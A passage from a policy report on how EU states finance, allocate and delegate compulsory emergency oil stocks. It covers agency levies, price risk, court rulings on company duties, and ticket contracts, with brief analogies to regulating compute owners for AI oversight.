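| Oil held, by actual weight | 20.9 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Debt | €2,210.5 million | €1,091 million |
| Debt per tonne owned | €109 | €292 |
| Average interest rate | 2.78% | 1.13% |
| Levy | €3.56 per tonne | €8 per 1,000 litres |
| Levy income in the year | €248.5 million | €97.1 million |
| Staff, full-time equivalent | 24.3 | 7.2 |

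EBV's oil includes 0.6 million tonnes that other companies own and keep at its disposal. The 2026 oil crisis will have changed both agencies' stocks since these accounts. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2026), a German ordinance of 17 March, temporarily allowed EBV to hold less than its legal minimum, including 400,000 tonnes less crude.

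Both agencies have few staff because they leave most of the physical work to storage companies. COVA spent €2.1 million on management and administration in 2025, under 3% of its costs.

Collecting the levy takes EBV more work than it takes COVA. EBV's members declare their own volumes, and EBV has to check them. In 2024–25 its checks on imports in 55 cases led to €1.8 million in late declarations and €566,000 in refunds. COVA has almost nothing to check, because the tax office collects its levy along with fuel duty and passes the money on about two months later. But COVA depends on the tax office's decisions. During the pandemic the government let companies postpone their payments, and COVA was still waiting for some of that money at the end of 2025.

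Belgium includes the agency's contribution in the maximum price that the government sets for fuel, and recalculates it every quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, FPS Economy started from fixed amounts of €2.98 per 1,000 litres for petrol and diesel. It then added the cost of financing 90 days of fuel at the current price:

price per tonne × interest rate × 90/365 × density

With petrol at €693.89 a tonne and interest at 6.10%, the financing part is €7.88 per 1,000 litres and the total is €10.86. The total for diesel is €12.02, and both totals equal a little over €14 a tonne. A minimum contribution may raise the amount.

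The Belgian formula adjusts automatically, so the agency does not have to argue over its income every year. However, the contribution follows the current price of oil, while the agency's loans reflect the prices it paid in the past. If the price of petrol halved, the contribution would fall by about 36%, to €6.92, but the agency would still owe the same amount. The government added the minimum by royal decree in June 2020, soon after the pandemic made oil prices collapse, presumably to close this gap.

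### When oil prices fall

An agency with debts is exposed to the oil price even if it does not want to trade. In the earlier example, if the price fell from €600 to €450 a tonne, the oil would be worth €450 million but the debt would still be €600 million. The agency's yearly costs would stay the same as long as it kept the oil. But if its duty shrank and it had to sell 200,000 tonnes, the sale would raise only €90 million towards loans of €120 million. Fuel buyers would go on paying interest on the remaining €30 million of debt, which would no longer be backed by oil.

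COVA went through a mild version of this in 2025. The euro price of crude fell by 26% over the year, and COVA wrote down its stocks by €184.6 million. About two-thirds of the write-down was on diesel, which had cost an average of €748 a tonne, while the crude, bought at an average of €317 a tonne, did not need writing down. COVA also lost €20.8 million selling 257,000 tonnes of diesel to make room for petrol. It had taken on extra diesel from 2022, when prices were high, which probably explains part of both losses. It made a surplus of €15.4 million on day-to-day operations but lost €190 million overall, and its equity fell from €762 million to €572 million.

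COVA was still in no danger, because its oil had a market value of €1,719 million and prices would have had to fall by about another 37% before the oil was worth less than the debt. Then the war with Iran sent prices up again in early 2026. Price rises can be as large as falls. The Brussels Times' *Belgian oil reserves* reported that the value of Belgium's stocks grew by about €1 billion in 2021–2022, to €2.2 billion.

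These gains and losses do no harm if the agency can wait. The state guarantee lets it wait, because lenders have no reason to demand repayment when prices are low. Financial reserves also help. EBV recorded €508.9 million of income from selling surplus oil in 2024–25, repaid €187.5 million of debt that year and took out no new long-term loans. It could do this because it had bought so much of its oil cheaply. A young agency that buys everything at current prices will lack such reserves for its first decade or so, and its statute should let it build them before anyone lowers the levy.

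Ministers can make the problem worse by ordering new stocks after a shock, when oil is most expensive. The Dutch order of 2022 was understandable, because nobody knew whether Russian diesel would keep flowing. A sensible law would let the agency add such stocks over several years, unless the minister declares that the oil is needed at once.

### When levy income shrinks or goes elsewhere

A levy on fuel sales brings in less as people buy electric cars. EBV's contribution income fell by 4.0% in 2023–24 because its members paid the levy on 2.9 million fewer tonnes of fuel (EBV 2024). It fell by another 0.6% the following year.

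The stock duty changes later than sales, and not always in the same direction, so the agency cannot sell oil, repay loans and give up tanks as fast as sales fall. Germany calculates the duty from average net imports over the past three years, or from the latest year if that is higher. In 2024, German consumption of the fuels held by EBV fell by 2.6%, yet EBV's duty rose slightly in July 2025 because 2021, a year of low net imports, had dropped out of the average. Storage contracts and loans also run for years, so costs fall more slowly than sales.

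COVA has the harder problem because the law fixes its rate but not its costs, and its storage rents rise with inflation. Between 2022 and 2025, its yearly costs rose from €65 million to €82 million while its income fell from €99 million to €97 million, so its operating surplus shrank from €34 million to €15 million. If COVA had paid 3% interest on all its debt in 2025, its interest bill would have been about €20 million higher, turning that surplus into an operating loss of about €5 million.

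The Dutch levy also falls on the wrong fuels. Drivers pay it on petrol, diesel and LPG, but airlines pay nothing, because the tax office collects the levy together with a duty from which jet fuel is exempt. Dutch forecasts show jet fuel consumption rising and road fuel consumption falling. The government also plans a much larger jet fuel stock, which drivers would pay for under current law. Germany avoids this by charging the same contribution on jet fuel and heating oil as on petrol and diesel.

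COVA has so far relied on cutting costs. It has moved oil from tanks to cheaper underground caverns, sublet tanks it didn't need and staggered the end dates of its storage contracts so that it can reduce its space year by year. Its storage costs fell slightly in 2025 despite inflation, but such savings eventually run out. The ministry's planned amendment of the stockholding act would allow the levy to rise with inflation and to change when costs do. It would also make COVA responsible for the entire national duty of 90 days of consumption. COVA expects its obligation to grow and has asked for a transition of several years. The size of the new levy was still under discussion in April 2026.

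EBV's yearly rate-setting is the better remedy, and it needs no amendment to the law. If sales in the example fell from 10 to 9 million tonnes, an agency with a fixed levy would be €3.8 million short. An agency that could reset its rate would cover the gap by raising the levy from €3.80 to €4.22 a tonne, which most drivers would not notice. But as sales keep falling, fewer and fewer buyers have to pay for the remaining stock, so the agency also has to reduce the stock in time. EBV expects its stockholding duty to fall markedly from 2027 at the latest and is already selling crude, repaying debt and choosing the length of new storage contracts carefully.

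A levy can also bring in more than the agency needs, which tempts governments to use the money for other purposes. Ireland charged 2 cents a litre for NORA, or €20 per 1,000 litres, two and a half times the Dutch rate. In 2020 the Irish parliament amended NORA's statute to create a Climate Action Fund and let the levy pay for it, so drivers were funding climate projects through a charge introduced for emergency oil. In October 2022 the government cut the levy to zero to offset a rise in carbon tax. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but they made the agency's income a tool of general policy. An agency with large loans could hardly have managed for long without income from the levy.

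The best protection is to keep the money out of the government's accounts and limit the rate to the agency's costs. German companies pay EBV directly, so a finance minister would need new legislation to redirect the contributions, and EBV's voting members would object. The directive's cap on fees would be a good model for limiting the rate if a national law extended it to the general levy. The cap should still allow for a reserve, because an agency that may charge only for the current year's costs has no savings to cover the loss when it must sell oil for less than it paid. A levy on compute owners to pay for AI inspectors would need both protections, since it too would raise money every year for an emergency that might never come.

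## Placing the duty on companies

A country without an agency, or with one that holds only part of the stocks, has to divide the remaining tonnage among private firms. The oil stocks directive sets only the national total, so each legislature must define its own company obligation, which is the quantity a refiner, importer or trader has to keep. National laws therefore use different calculation methods and reference periods, as Squire Patton Boggs points out. Companies in Germany and Bulgaria have gone to court over these choices, because the formula can determine whether a firm has to buy tens of thousands of tonnes of oil.

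### From a national total to a company's quantity

Sweden relied entirely on companies in 2008 and still does. Its current statute took effect on 30 December 2012 and has separate chapters on the storage requirement, the use of reserves, supervision and appeals, according to the summary in UNEP's *Lag (2012:806) om beredskapslagring av olja* (2012). The government's draft, Regeringen's *En ny lag om beredskapslagring av olja* (2012), took the national total from the directive's formula. The Swedish Energy Agency's *Emergency oil stocks* explains how the agency divides the total among firms:

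1. The agency sets the size of the national reserve each year.
2. It decides which importers, sellers and consumers of oil must hold stocks.
3. It sets a percentage for each fuel, a task it has under FAOLEX's *Regulation (2012:873) on emergency storage of oil* (2012).
4. It works out each firm's quantity from what the firm sold or consumed in the previous calendar year, and the firm holds that quantity from 1 July to 30 June.

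If a state needs 2 million tonnes of emergency stocks and companies sold 8 million tonnes of the relevant fuels last year, each company has to hold 25% of the amount it sold. A company that sold 400,000 tonnes has to hold 100,000 tonnes, which is about 91 days of its sales.

A state can get the mix of fuels it wants by setting a separate percentage for each fuel, but two firms with equal sales may then have to hold quite different amounts. If half of the 8 million tonnes was petrol and half diesel, the state could reach the same 2 million tonnes with 30% for petrol and 20% for diesel. A firm with 5% of all sales would then hold 120,000 tonnes if it sold only petrol and 80,000 if it sold only diesel.

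The statute also has to set one point in the supply chain at which fuel counts toward the duty. The same litre may pass from an importer to a wholesaler and then to a filling station, and a duty on every sale would count it three times. But a duty on sellers alone would miss a factory that imports fuel for its own boilers, which is presumably why Sweden includes consumers. West Germany's 1965 stockholding act avoided the difficulty by covering only firms that imported oil products or made them from imported crude, so companies that only distributed fuel had no duty.

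The German act also used fixed numbers of days. An importer had to hold as much oil as it had imported in an average 45 days of the previous year, and a refiner as much as it had produced in 65 days. A company could calculate its duty from its own books, without an order from an official. However, fixed numbers of days don't guarantee that the companies' stocks add up to the national total, whereas the Swedish agency can adjust its percentages every year.

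Bulgaria's law requires anyone who trades in the listed energy products to declare the previous year's imports and arrivals from other EU countries by 15 February, and the customs service supplies its own figures. The state reserve agency then orders each company to hold part of the total, in proportion to its share of the combined net imports of all the companies covered. Many more products create a duty than can be used to meet it. Importing petroleum coke, a solid fuel left over from refining, creates a duty, but a company can meet it only with crude oil or with petrol, diesel and similar fuels, heavy fuel oil or liquefied gas.

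| | Sweden | Bulgaria | West Germany, 1965 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Importers, sellers and consumers | Importers and producers | Importers and producers |
| Measured by | Sales or consumption | Share of net imports | Imports or production |
| Quantity | Percentage for each fuel, set yearly | Share of the total, set yearly | 45 or 65 days, fixed by law |
| Storage year | From 1 July | From 1 July | From 1 January |

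The gap between the end of the reference year and the start of the storage year allows time to compile the reference year's figures. Under the German act, a new quantity applied from 1 January, before anyone had complete figures for the year just ended, so officials could not establish or punish a breach in the first months of the year. The government's amending bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über Mindestvorräte an Erdölerzeugnissen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1973), therefore moved the date to 1 April.

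### Small firms, newcomers and firms that leave

Most formulas need an exemption for the smallest firms, because inspecting a company that should hold a few tonnes costs more than the oil is worth to the country. Denmark's 2012 act, published by Retsinformation, exempted producers below 1,000 tonnes of crude oil equivalent and firms that only reprocess waste oil. The remaining firms have to hold more oil to make up the difference. If exempt firms had 4% of sales in the example above, the other firms' percentage would rise from 25% to about 26%, and the firm with 400,000 tonnes of sales would hold about 104,200 tonnes instead of 100,000.

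A simple threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. With a threshold of 5,000 tonnes and a rate of 25%, a firm that sells 4,999 tonnes need not hold any stocks, while one that sells 5,001 must hold 1,250 tonnes. The German bill of 1973 instead exempted every firm's first 5,000 tonnes in each product group, so a firm with 5,001 tonnes would have had almost no duty. The government expected this to free many small firms from the duty without noticeably reducing total stocks. Linked companies had to share one allowance, as did a company and any owners who together held more than a quarter of its shares. This rule addresses the European Commission's worry that a firm could escape the duty by splitting into smaller ones.

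New companies have no sales from the previous year on which to base a duty. Under a formula like Sweden's, a company that started selling fuel in January 2026 would have no duty until July 2027, unless the law had a separate rule for such firms, and would then have to provide its full stock at once. To keep the market open to new competitors, the German government's bill spread the build-up over two years. A new importer would have held nothing in its first three months, 8 days of imports in the next quarter, and 8 more days each quarter until the full duty of 70 days applied. The bill denied this relief to firms if they, or companies linked to them, had been in the business during the previous two years.

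Because the duty is based on a past reference year, it becomes heavier relative to sales when a company shrinks. If the firm in the example lost half its customers, its 100,000 tonnes would equal six months of its new sales. The German bill required the authority to reduce a firm's duty, on application, if the firm had stopped or substantially cut its imports or production for the long term. This is fair to the company, but halving its duty may leave the state 50,000 tonnes short until the next yearly calculation, and the directive still requires the state to meet its own total. A drafter should probably plan for a small surplus. In Denmark, the minister may allow a firm that temporarily no longer qualifies for the duty to remain covered.

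### Who pays, and why independent importers object

The company pays first, since it must buy, store and finance the oil. Whether it can recover the cost from its customers depends on the market. The German government estimated in 1973 that adding 25 days to the duty would cost an average of 1.60 marks a tonne, and that recovering all of this from customers would raise prices by at most 0.15 pfennigs a litre. The increase was about 0.2% of the price of petrol or diesel but 1.7% of the price of heavy fuel oil, which was much cheaper.

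An average like this hides differences between firms. Suppose a refiner and an importer each sell 400,000 tonnes a year and must each hold 100,000. The refiner already keeps 40 days of oil for its own operations and the importer keeps 15, and both may count that oil toward the duty. The refiner must then add about 56,000 tonnes and the importer about 84,000. If oil costs €600 a tonne, storage costs €20 a tonne a year, and the refiner borrows at 4% and the importer at 7%, the duty costs the refiner about €6 per tonne sold and the importer about €13.

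If refiners set the market price and raise it by €6, the importer still loses about €7 a tonne, or €2.7 million a year. It also carries more price risk. A fall in the price from €600 to €450 a tonne would cut the value of its extra stock by about €12.5 million, more than twice what the duty costs it in a normal year. Refiners lose money on compulsory stocks too, but the duty can improve their position against independent importers. Unsurprisingly, independent importers brought the leading constitutional case.

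### The German judgment of 1971

Four companies challenged the act of 1965 in the Federal Constitutional Court case *BVerfGE 30, 292* (1971). They belonged to a group of about twenty independent importers, which had no ties to refiners and competed with the large oil companies, mainly in light heating oil. In the 1960s the group brought in between 10% and 20% of Germany's imports of petrol, diesel and light heating oil, but it held no more than 4% of the compulsory stocks of any of these fuels. The act, which paid importers nothing for holding stocks, phased in the duty over four years and required the full 45 days from 1 January 1970.

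The importers said the duty made no commercial sense for them. They had little storage because they sold most of their oil at the port to wholesalers with tanks, and they needed stocks of heating oil only in winter. They could not raise prices because they competed with firms that had lower costs, and they expected to be driven out of business or forced to join larger firms. They relied on the constitutional rights to occupational freedom, property, general freedom of action and equality. The government replied that almost all of Germany's crude came from politically unstable regions, that voluntary stocks fluctuated too much to be reliable, and that importers could pass the cost on to their customers.

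The court found nothing unconstitutional in the state drafting private firms into a public task. Private businesses normally supply the economy with essential goods, and the act required companies to do more of what already belonged to their trade rather than perform the work of a public authority. The court also rejected the view that anyone who helps the state with a public task automatically deserves compensation. The limits on what the state can require of companies come from fundamental rights, above all occupational freedom under Article 12 of the German constitution.

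It then asked how deeply the act cut into that freedom. Rules that keep people out of an occupation need a stronger justification than rules on how they practise it. The duty would have counted as a restriction on the choice of occupation only if importers in general could no longer make a business of importing oil. The hardship of individual firms was not enough, and the court did not find that the trade as a whole faced ruin. It therefore treated the act as a rule on how importers worked, and tested its proportionality in four steps:

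1. **Purpose.** The act needed a legitimate public aim. Security of supply was one, and parliament did not have to wait and see whether the oil industry could cope with a crisis. A second aim, to protect German coal mining by making heating oil dearer, was also lawful.
2. **Suitability.** The duty had to help achieve the aims. Stocks plainly improved security, and their cost made oil less competitive.
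3. **Necessity.** No milder measure could be available that was clearly as effective.
4. **Reasonableness.** The burden on the trade as a whole could not be out of proportion to the public benefit.

The importers mainly contested whether the duty was necessary. They proposed lower stocks in summer, but the court answered that a crisis could come in summer and set off panic buying. They proposed that only crude importers should hold stocks, but refined products are ready for use, and the products Germany bought from its neighbours came from the same oilfields. They also wanted the duty to fall on wholesalers, storage companies and large users. The court accepted that parliament could have included these firms, but thought they could not fully replace importers. Storage by the state alone would have required costly new facilities and direct federal intervention in the market.

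This part of the judgment is of limited help to governments today, because the court required each alternative to serve both aims, and some of the importers' proposals would have done little for coal. Exempting a group with such a small share of the stocks might have barely reduced the country's security, but it would have favoured imports that competed with German mines. A government defending a modern law whose only purpose is security would have to answer the same objections without the argument about coal.

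In judging whether the duty was reasonable, the court called energy security a public interest of the highest rank. It reasoned that importers already kept some stocks, so the act only increased an existing burden. Anyone who chose to trade in a commodity so dependent on imports and so exposed to crises had to expect public obligations. The act did not stop firms from raising prices, and parliament did not have to guarantee that market conditions would allow this.

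The importers nevertheless won on one point. A rule may be proportionate for a trade as a whole and still be unconstitutional if it burdens a recognisable group within the trade much more heavily without good reason. Independent importers had less capital than importers owned by refiners, and no parent company to help them. In early 1970 other firms held 14% to 18% of compulsory stocks for the independents, compared with 58% to 65% for the importers that refiners controlled. The government's draft would have let officials cut an independent importer's duty to as little as 25 days, but a parliamentary committee had removed the clause. The act violated occupational freedom together with the right to equality because it treated the independents the same as other importers despite these differences.

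The court left the act in force and told parliament to choose a remedy. The 1973 bill gave independent importers more time, requiring them to hold 25 days of stocks from 1974, 45 from 1977 and 70 from 1979, while other importers moved to 70 days in 1975. The government rejected case-by-case relief because it expected years of lawsuits and thought some firms would arrange their business to qualify. That was sensible for a regulator with few staff, though a longer deadline only postpones a structural disadvantage. The government then proposed an agency in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (1978). Since 1998 the Erdölbevorratungsverband has held all of Germany's emergency stocks.

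The court rejected the property claim entirely. It reasoned that the property guarantee protects what a person has already earned, while occupational freedom protects the activity of earning. The storage duty regulated the companies' conduct as traders, so it did not affect their property rights. The court left open whether the same would hold for a duty so heavy that it damaged the substance of a business.

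### Trade Express-L and Devnia Tsiment

German importers had to store the kind of fuel they sold, but Bulgaria's state reserve agency ordered two companies to store a kind they didn't use. Trade Express-L and the cement maker Devnia Tsiment had each imported a different kind of petroleum product from the one they were told to hold. Both challenged the orders in the administrative court in Varna. The court sent questions in the Trade Express-L case to the EU's highest court in June 2022 (Administrativen sad Varna, 2022), and the Devnia Tsiment case followed.

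Such a duty can be large. In a parallel case, described in the Varna court's order of December 2022, the applicant is Solvay Sodi, which imported about 295,800 tonnes of petroleum coke in 2021 as the main fuel for its power plant. The agency ordered it to keep 53,422 tonnes of heavy fuel oil for a year from July 2022. Solvay Sodi neither used nor traded heavy fuel oil, its tanks were far too small, and it already had to keep coke and diesel in reserve under Bulgaria's energy law. It said the quantity was close to Bulgaria's yearly consumption of heavy fuel oil. A court expert found that the agency had applied the formula correctly but that the burden on the company was significant.

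The agency argued that the company had other ways to comply. Storage firms had reported room for about 65,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and the law allowed the company to replace part of its quantity with petrol or diesel, or to pay others to hold some of it. Solvay Sodi said it had asked the storage firms and none had enough room. While the case was pending, the agency fined it 26.7 million leva (about €13.7 million).

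The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the two other companies' cases in April 2024. *Wyrok Trybunału (trzecia izba) z dnia 30 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024) held that a member state may meet its duty by storing only some kinds of petroleum product, and that it may place the duty on a company because that company imported a listed product. Most importantly, it held that a state may make an importer of one product hold stocks of another, even if the company doesn't use the second product, that product has no connection with its business and the cost is considerable, provided that the duty is proportionate.

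The court read the directive together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Articles 16 and 17 protect the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest and go no further than necessary. The court therefore settled the question of principle and left the national court to decide whether a particular order goes too far.

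The test gives a mixed result on Solvay Sodi's facts. The duty has a basis in law, and security of supply is a recognised public interest. The link between coke and fuel oil also has some basis, because coke imports count towards the net-import figure that the directive uses to calculate a state's duty. Under that formula, 295,800 tonnes of coke add about 77,700 tonnes of crude oil equivalent to the 90-day requirement, which is more than the company was asked to store.

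Necessity is harder to show. If one company's stock equalled a year of national demand for heavy fuel oil, much of it would be of little use in a crisis, and diesel would serve the country better. Paying a fee to a public body that holds stocks would also burden a soda maker less than buying and storing a fuel it can't use. The government could answer that the company was free to substitute other fuels or pay someone else to hold the stock, but that answer depends on whether anyone offered enough storage at a bearable price. A statute that creates such a duty should allow fines only once such an offer exists.

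### What a state may demand without compensation

Under the two courts' rulings, a state may make private companies buy and keep oil at their own expense, in quantities their business doesn't need, without guaranteeing that they recover the cost. The German court said explicitly that no general right to compensation exists. The EU court made proportionality its only condition and did not mention payment, although a national court could still consider the lack of payment when it weighs the burden on companies.

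Austria's Constitutional Court has set some limits on these duties. In VfGH (1989), it accepted a general duty on importers but struck down a rule that forced companies to contract with a storage firm whose debts the state guaranteed. In VfGH (2000), it found a duty to keep the stocks inside Austria proportionate. A legislature can apparently set strict requirements for the result, but it needs better reasons to dictate a company's business partner as well.

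None of these rulings specifies how large a burden must be to make a duty disproportionate. The German court decided only that parliament had to take the position of independent importers into account. It did not rule on whether refiners also had an unfair advantage over them, or on what the state would owe a company ruined by the duty. A careful drafter would therefore include a hardship clause with clear criteria and let firms without storage pay instead of holding oil.

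If the danger were serious, a court would probably accept the purpose of a halt order and tell compute owners that they could have foreseen public obligations when they chose their business. But the oil judgments concern companies that kept trading while bearing an extra cost, whereas a halt order would stop the trading. A court might still treat a halt of a few days as a rule on how a firm conducts its business. A halt of many months could make that business impossible and leave expensive chips idle. That would trigger the stricter test for limits on the choice of occupation and raise the question about property that the German court left open.

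## Meeting the duty through tickets and delegation

A company that must hold emergency oil can often pay an agency or another company to hold it instead, which is called delegation. Bulgaria's state reserve agency pointed out this option to Solvay Sodi. Companies usually delegate to each other through a contract called a ticket. The seller keeps a set quantity of oil available for a set period. The buyer pays a fee, counts the oil towards its own duty and may buy it in a crisis.

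When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2008, it hoped for the "eradication of the problematic use of 'ticket' contracts", according to its 2017 evaluation. Several states relied heavily on tickets, which raised doubts about whether the oil would be available in an emergency. The Council of the EU was more favourable to tickets. The directive's articles don't mention them, but its preamble accepts them as useful if they meet all the directive's requirements.

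### What the company owns and what it pays for

Companies can meet their duty in four ways, which differ mainly in who owns the oil.

| Arrangement | Owner of the oil | What the company pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Own tanks | The company | The oil, the interest on it and the upkeep of the tanks |
| Leased tanks | The company | The oil, the interest on it and rent |
| Delegation to an agency | Usually the agency | A service, at no more than its full cost |
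| Ticket | The seller | The reservation, and the oil only if the company buys it |

A company that owns its emergency oil ties up money in it and loses when the price falls. Companies can avoid both problems by buying tickets or delegating to an agency. A company that delegates pays the agency a fee for that service, whereas most agencies are funded by a general levy.

Ownership and tickets can be hard to tell apart when a bank is involved. *UK Emergency Oil Stocks* (2015), guidance from the British energy department (DECC) withdrawn in January 2021, noted that some companies let a bank own their stocks. DECC treated such oil as the company's own if the company managed it from day to day and could freely dispose of it in a supply crisis. If the company didn't have day-to-day control, the rules on tickets applied. This test is sensible because a government in an emergency needs to know who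 can move the oil more than who legally owns it.

Agencies buy tickets too. Ireland's agency, NORA, had to hold 1,588,480 tonnes of refined products and 70,000 tonnes of crude in 2024. It owns part of its stocks and covers the rest with short-term tickets, held in Ireland and other member states, that give it an option to buy the oil in an emergency. States cannot count tickets as specific stocks, because the state or its agency must own those.

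### A ticket from offer to expiry

Suppose an importer has to hold 30,000 tonnes of oil but expects to have only 27,000 from July to September. It needs a ticket for the missing 3,000 tonnes. *Hot Ticket*, an article in the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases, describes how the importer would get one. The article is based on a talk by Amedeo Giammattei, a co-founder of the online ticket exchange OTX.

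A seller first works out how much oil it can spare over the next month, few quarters or year. Some states require sellers to register. The seller then looks for a buyer directly, through a broker or on an exchange such as OTX, which opened in April 2014 and grew to more than 130 members. The seller can be a company from the United States or Switzerland, as long as the oil is in the EU.

The two companies agree on the product, the quantity, the depot, the period, a monthly fee and a fixed price at which the buyer may purchase the oil. Three months is a common minimum, but some countries allow tickets for a month, a week or a day.

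The product affects how much of the duty a ticket covers. Under the British rules, 3,000 tonnes of refined product counted as 3,195 tonnes of crude oil equivalent, while 3,000 tonnes of crude counted as 2,880. Suppliers of petrol, diesel and jet fuel also had to hold 22.5 days of each as finished fuel, either in tanks or through tickets, and a ticket on crude did not count towards that requirement.

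Next comes approval. In Britain no ticket counted until the energy secretary had authorised it. Either company could apply, and the application had to give:

- the names and contact details of both companies
- the exact depot, refinery or storage site
- the type and quantity of oil
- the period, which had to be at least a month and preferably one or more calendar quarters

DECC generally wanted a month's notice, but it could approve a domestic ticket during the month the ticket covered if a company would otherwise have fallen short. It normally approved tickets unless doing so would put the UK in breach of the directive, for example because officials doubted that the oil existed. If the oil was in another country, that country's government also had to agree.

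While the ticket runs, the seller reports to the authorities every month to prove that it still has the oil. In Britain, buyers and sellers both had to file returns, which officials could then compare. DECC's guidance also contained a template for a binding direction to ticket sellers, and breaking a direction was a criminal offence. If the oil became unavailable, the ticket stopped counting and the buyer, who stayed responsible throughout, had to find a replacement.

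When the ticket expires, the seller can use or sell the oil, and the buyer is 3,000 tonnes short again unless it renews the ticket or buys its own oil. A country that relies on three-month tickets therefore has to replace that part of its reserve four times a year. If a crisis begins in September, buyers may find nobody willing to sell tickets for October.

A crisis during the ticket's term can also give the seller a strong reason to try to get out of the contract. If the contract lets the importer buy 3,000 tonnes at €600 a tonne and the market price rises to €900, the importer can save €900,000 by buying. The seller gives up the same amount, perhaps in return for a fee of €9,000. The penalty for not delivering therefore has to exceed any likely rise in price. A contract at the market price of the day would remove the seller's temptation, but it would also give the buyer less reason to buy.

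The option in a ticket belongs to the buyer, so a government that wants the oil on the market needs its own power over either the buying or the selling company. The European Commission has suggested that states explain in their January reports how they would release oil under tickets.

### What a ticket costs

Tickets are usually much cheaper than storing oil. When Giammattei spoke, soon after 2014, they cost between €0.40 and €0.60 a tonne per month. The price had reached €1 at times during 2014, and his company had seen prices as high as €10 before that. The table applies these prices to the importer's missing 3,000 tonnes. For comparison, it also shows the average cost of company stocks in the Commission's 2007 survey (€48 a tonne per year) and the cost to an importer that pays €600 a tonne for oil, 7% interest and €20 a tonne per year for storage.

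| Illustrative cost of covering 3,000 tonnes for three months | Per tonne and month | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, soon after 2014 | €0.40–0.60 | €3,600–5,400 |
| Ticket, at times in 2014 | €1 | €9,000 |
| Ticket, highest price Giammattei reported | €10 | €90,000 |
| Own oil, company average in 2007 | €4 | €36,000 |
| Own oil, importer borrowing at 7% | €5.17 | €46,500 |

A ticket at €1 costs between a fifth and a quarter as much as owning the oil, while one at €10 costs about twice as much as owning it. These prices are roughly a decade old, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to what a company would pay today.

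The gap is similar for a whole terminal. S&P Global Energy's *EU oil stocks reform unlikely to revise 90-day storage target* (2026) reports an estimate that a 500,000 cubic metre terminal would cost €50 million to build and another €200 million to fill, mostly with crude. Interest at 4% on that €250 million would be €10 million a year, before staff costs. Tickets on the same volume, about 425,000 tonnes, would cost €5.1 million a year at €1 per tonne per month.

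Sellers can charge so little because they already hold the oil for their own business, so the fee doesn't have to pay for the oil or the tank. Giammattei called it pure profit. The fee depends on how much spare oil there is. Tickets were cheap when he spoke because oil companies had filled their tanks to profit from the price structure at the time, so many firms had oil to offer and few needed any. In a shortage, companies draw down their stocks, and ticket prices should rise just when the reserve matters most. An importer that relies on tickets therefore avoids the risk of a falling oil price but takes on the risk of a rising ticket price.

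### To whom a company may delegate

Article 8 of the directive gives every company with a stock duty the right to delegate at least part of it. The company may choose among four kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|
| The agency of the state that imposes the duty | None beyond the agency's published terms |
| Another state's agency that has declared itself willing | Prior approval by both states |
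| A company with spare oil or storage elsewhere in the EU | Prior approval by both states |
| A company with spare oil or storage in the same state | Prior notice to the state, which may set limits or conditions |

Any change to a delegation abroad needs fresh approval from both states, and a change to a domestic delegation counts as a new delegation. A company that wants to move its reserved oil from one depot to another may therefore have to repeat the paperwork, but this keeps the official record of the oil's location accurate.

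States may restrict the right to delegate, but a state may set the limit below 30% of a company's duty only if it has an agency that must accept enough oil to bring the share up to 30%. The threshold was 10% until the end of 2017. A state with such an agency can therefore ban tickets altogether. A state may also require companies to delegate part of their duty to its agency, much as France does with its committee of the oil trade.

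The right to delegate doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept. Only an agency can be required to accept, and according to the preamble, other parties remain free to refuse. In a country without an agency, a small importer may therefore find nobody willing to take on its duty. Legislators who want to protect small firms should set up an agency that has to accept their delegations, at least up to the 30%.

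The state must tell companies, at least 200 days before the storage period starts, how it will calculate their duty. Companies must decide at least 170 days before the start whether to delegate to an agency. For a period starting on 1 July 2027, the deadlines are 13 December 2026 and 12 January 2027. The state only has to announce the method by its deadline, not the tonnage, so a company may have to choose before anyone has complete figures for 2026. If the state misses its deadline, the company may delegate to an agency at any time.

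A company that takes on another company's duty may not pass it on. DECC took this to require a direct contract between the buyer and whoever held and managed the oil, and it warned that handing the duty to an intermediary was likely to be unlawful. A broker could introduce the two parties but could not buy tickets from one firm and resell them to another. The ban keeps the chain of contracts short enough for an inspector to follow, and it prevents one middleman's failure from leaving several buyers without oil. The ban doesn't apply when a company delegates its duty to an agency, which may still hire storage firms.

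### Oil stored in another country

A country with few tanks can hold stocks in a neighbour's, and most of the legal difficulty with tickets concerns these cross-border stocks. Until the end of 2012, EU law required the two governments to sign a bilateral agreement before either could count oil stored in the other country. The directive replaced this requirement with approval of each delegation. The aim was to help companies use their new right to delegate, but the preamble doesn't explain the change or how far it goes.

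The directive doesn't mention bilateral agreements, and governments and companies interpreted the omission differently. The rules for cross-border stocks are scattered over several articles, and some readers concluded that the directive now forbade such agreements. Others thought a government could hardly guarantee access to oil abroad without one. Article 5 lets each state set limits or extra conditions for storing its emergency oil outside its territory, which seems to allow bilateral agreements. Britain negotiated memoranda of understanding with some countries, while Sweden told DECC that it didn't need one. NORA keeps stocks only in member states that have a bilateral agreement with Ireland.

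The replies to the Commission's consultation for the 2017 evaluation were as divided as national practice. Belgium complained that more and more states were asking for memoranda, which it thought inconsistent with a single energy market. Germany considered it an extra burden to approve each arrangement. Trade associations asked for an EU-wide register and wanted the Commission to enforce what they took to be a ban on bilateral agreements. UPEI, which represents independent fuel suppliers, proposed clear rules instead of prior approval by the company's own state. Nineteen percent of respondents said that the directive had not made cross-border stocks more transparent. The Commission accepted that the rules needed clarifying, and its check of national laws suggested that some states had not properly transposed the right to delegate across borders.

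Trinomics also said the cross-border rules should be improved. The Commission amended other parts of the directive in 2018, but dealt with cross-border stocks through a website.

The site, called XEOS, opened in June 2023. According to the European Commission, it works as follows:

1. A company or agency enters a request to hold stocks in another member state.
2. The authorities of the states involved check the information and can discuss it with each other and the applicant.
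3. The authorities approve the request on the platform.
4. They can also use the platform to coordinate inspections of the oil.

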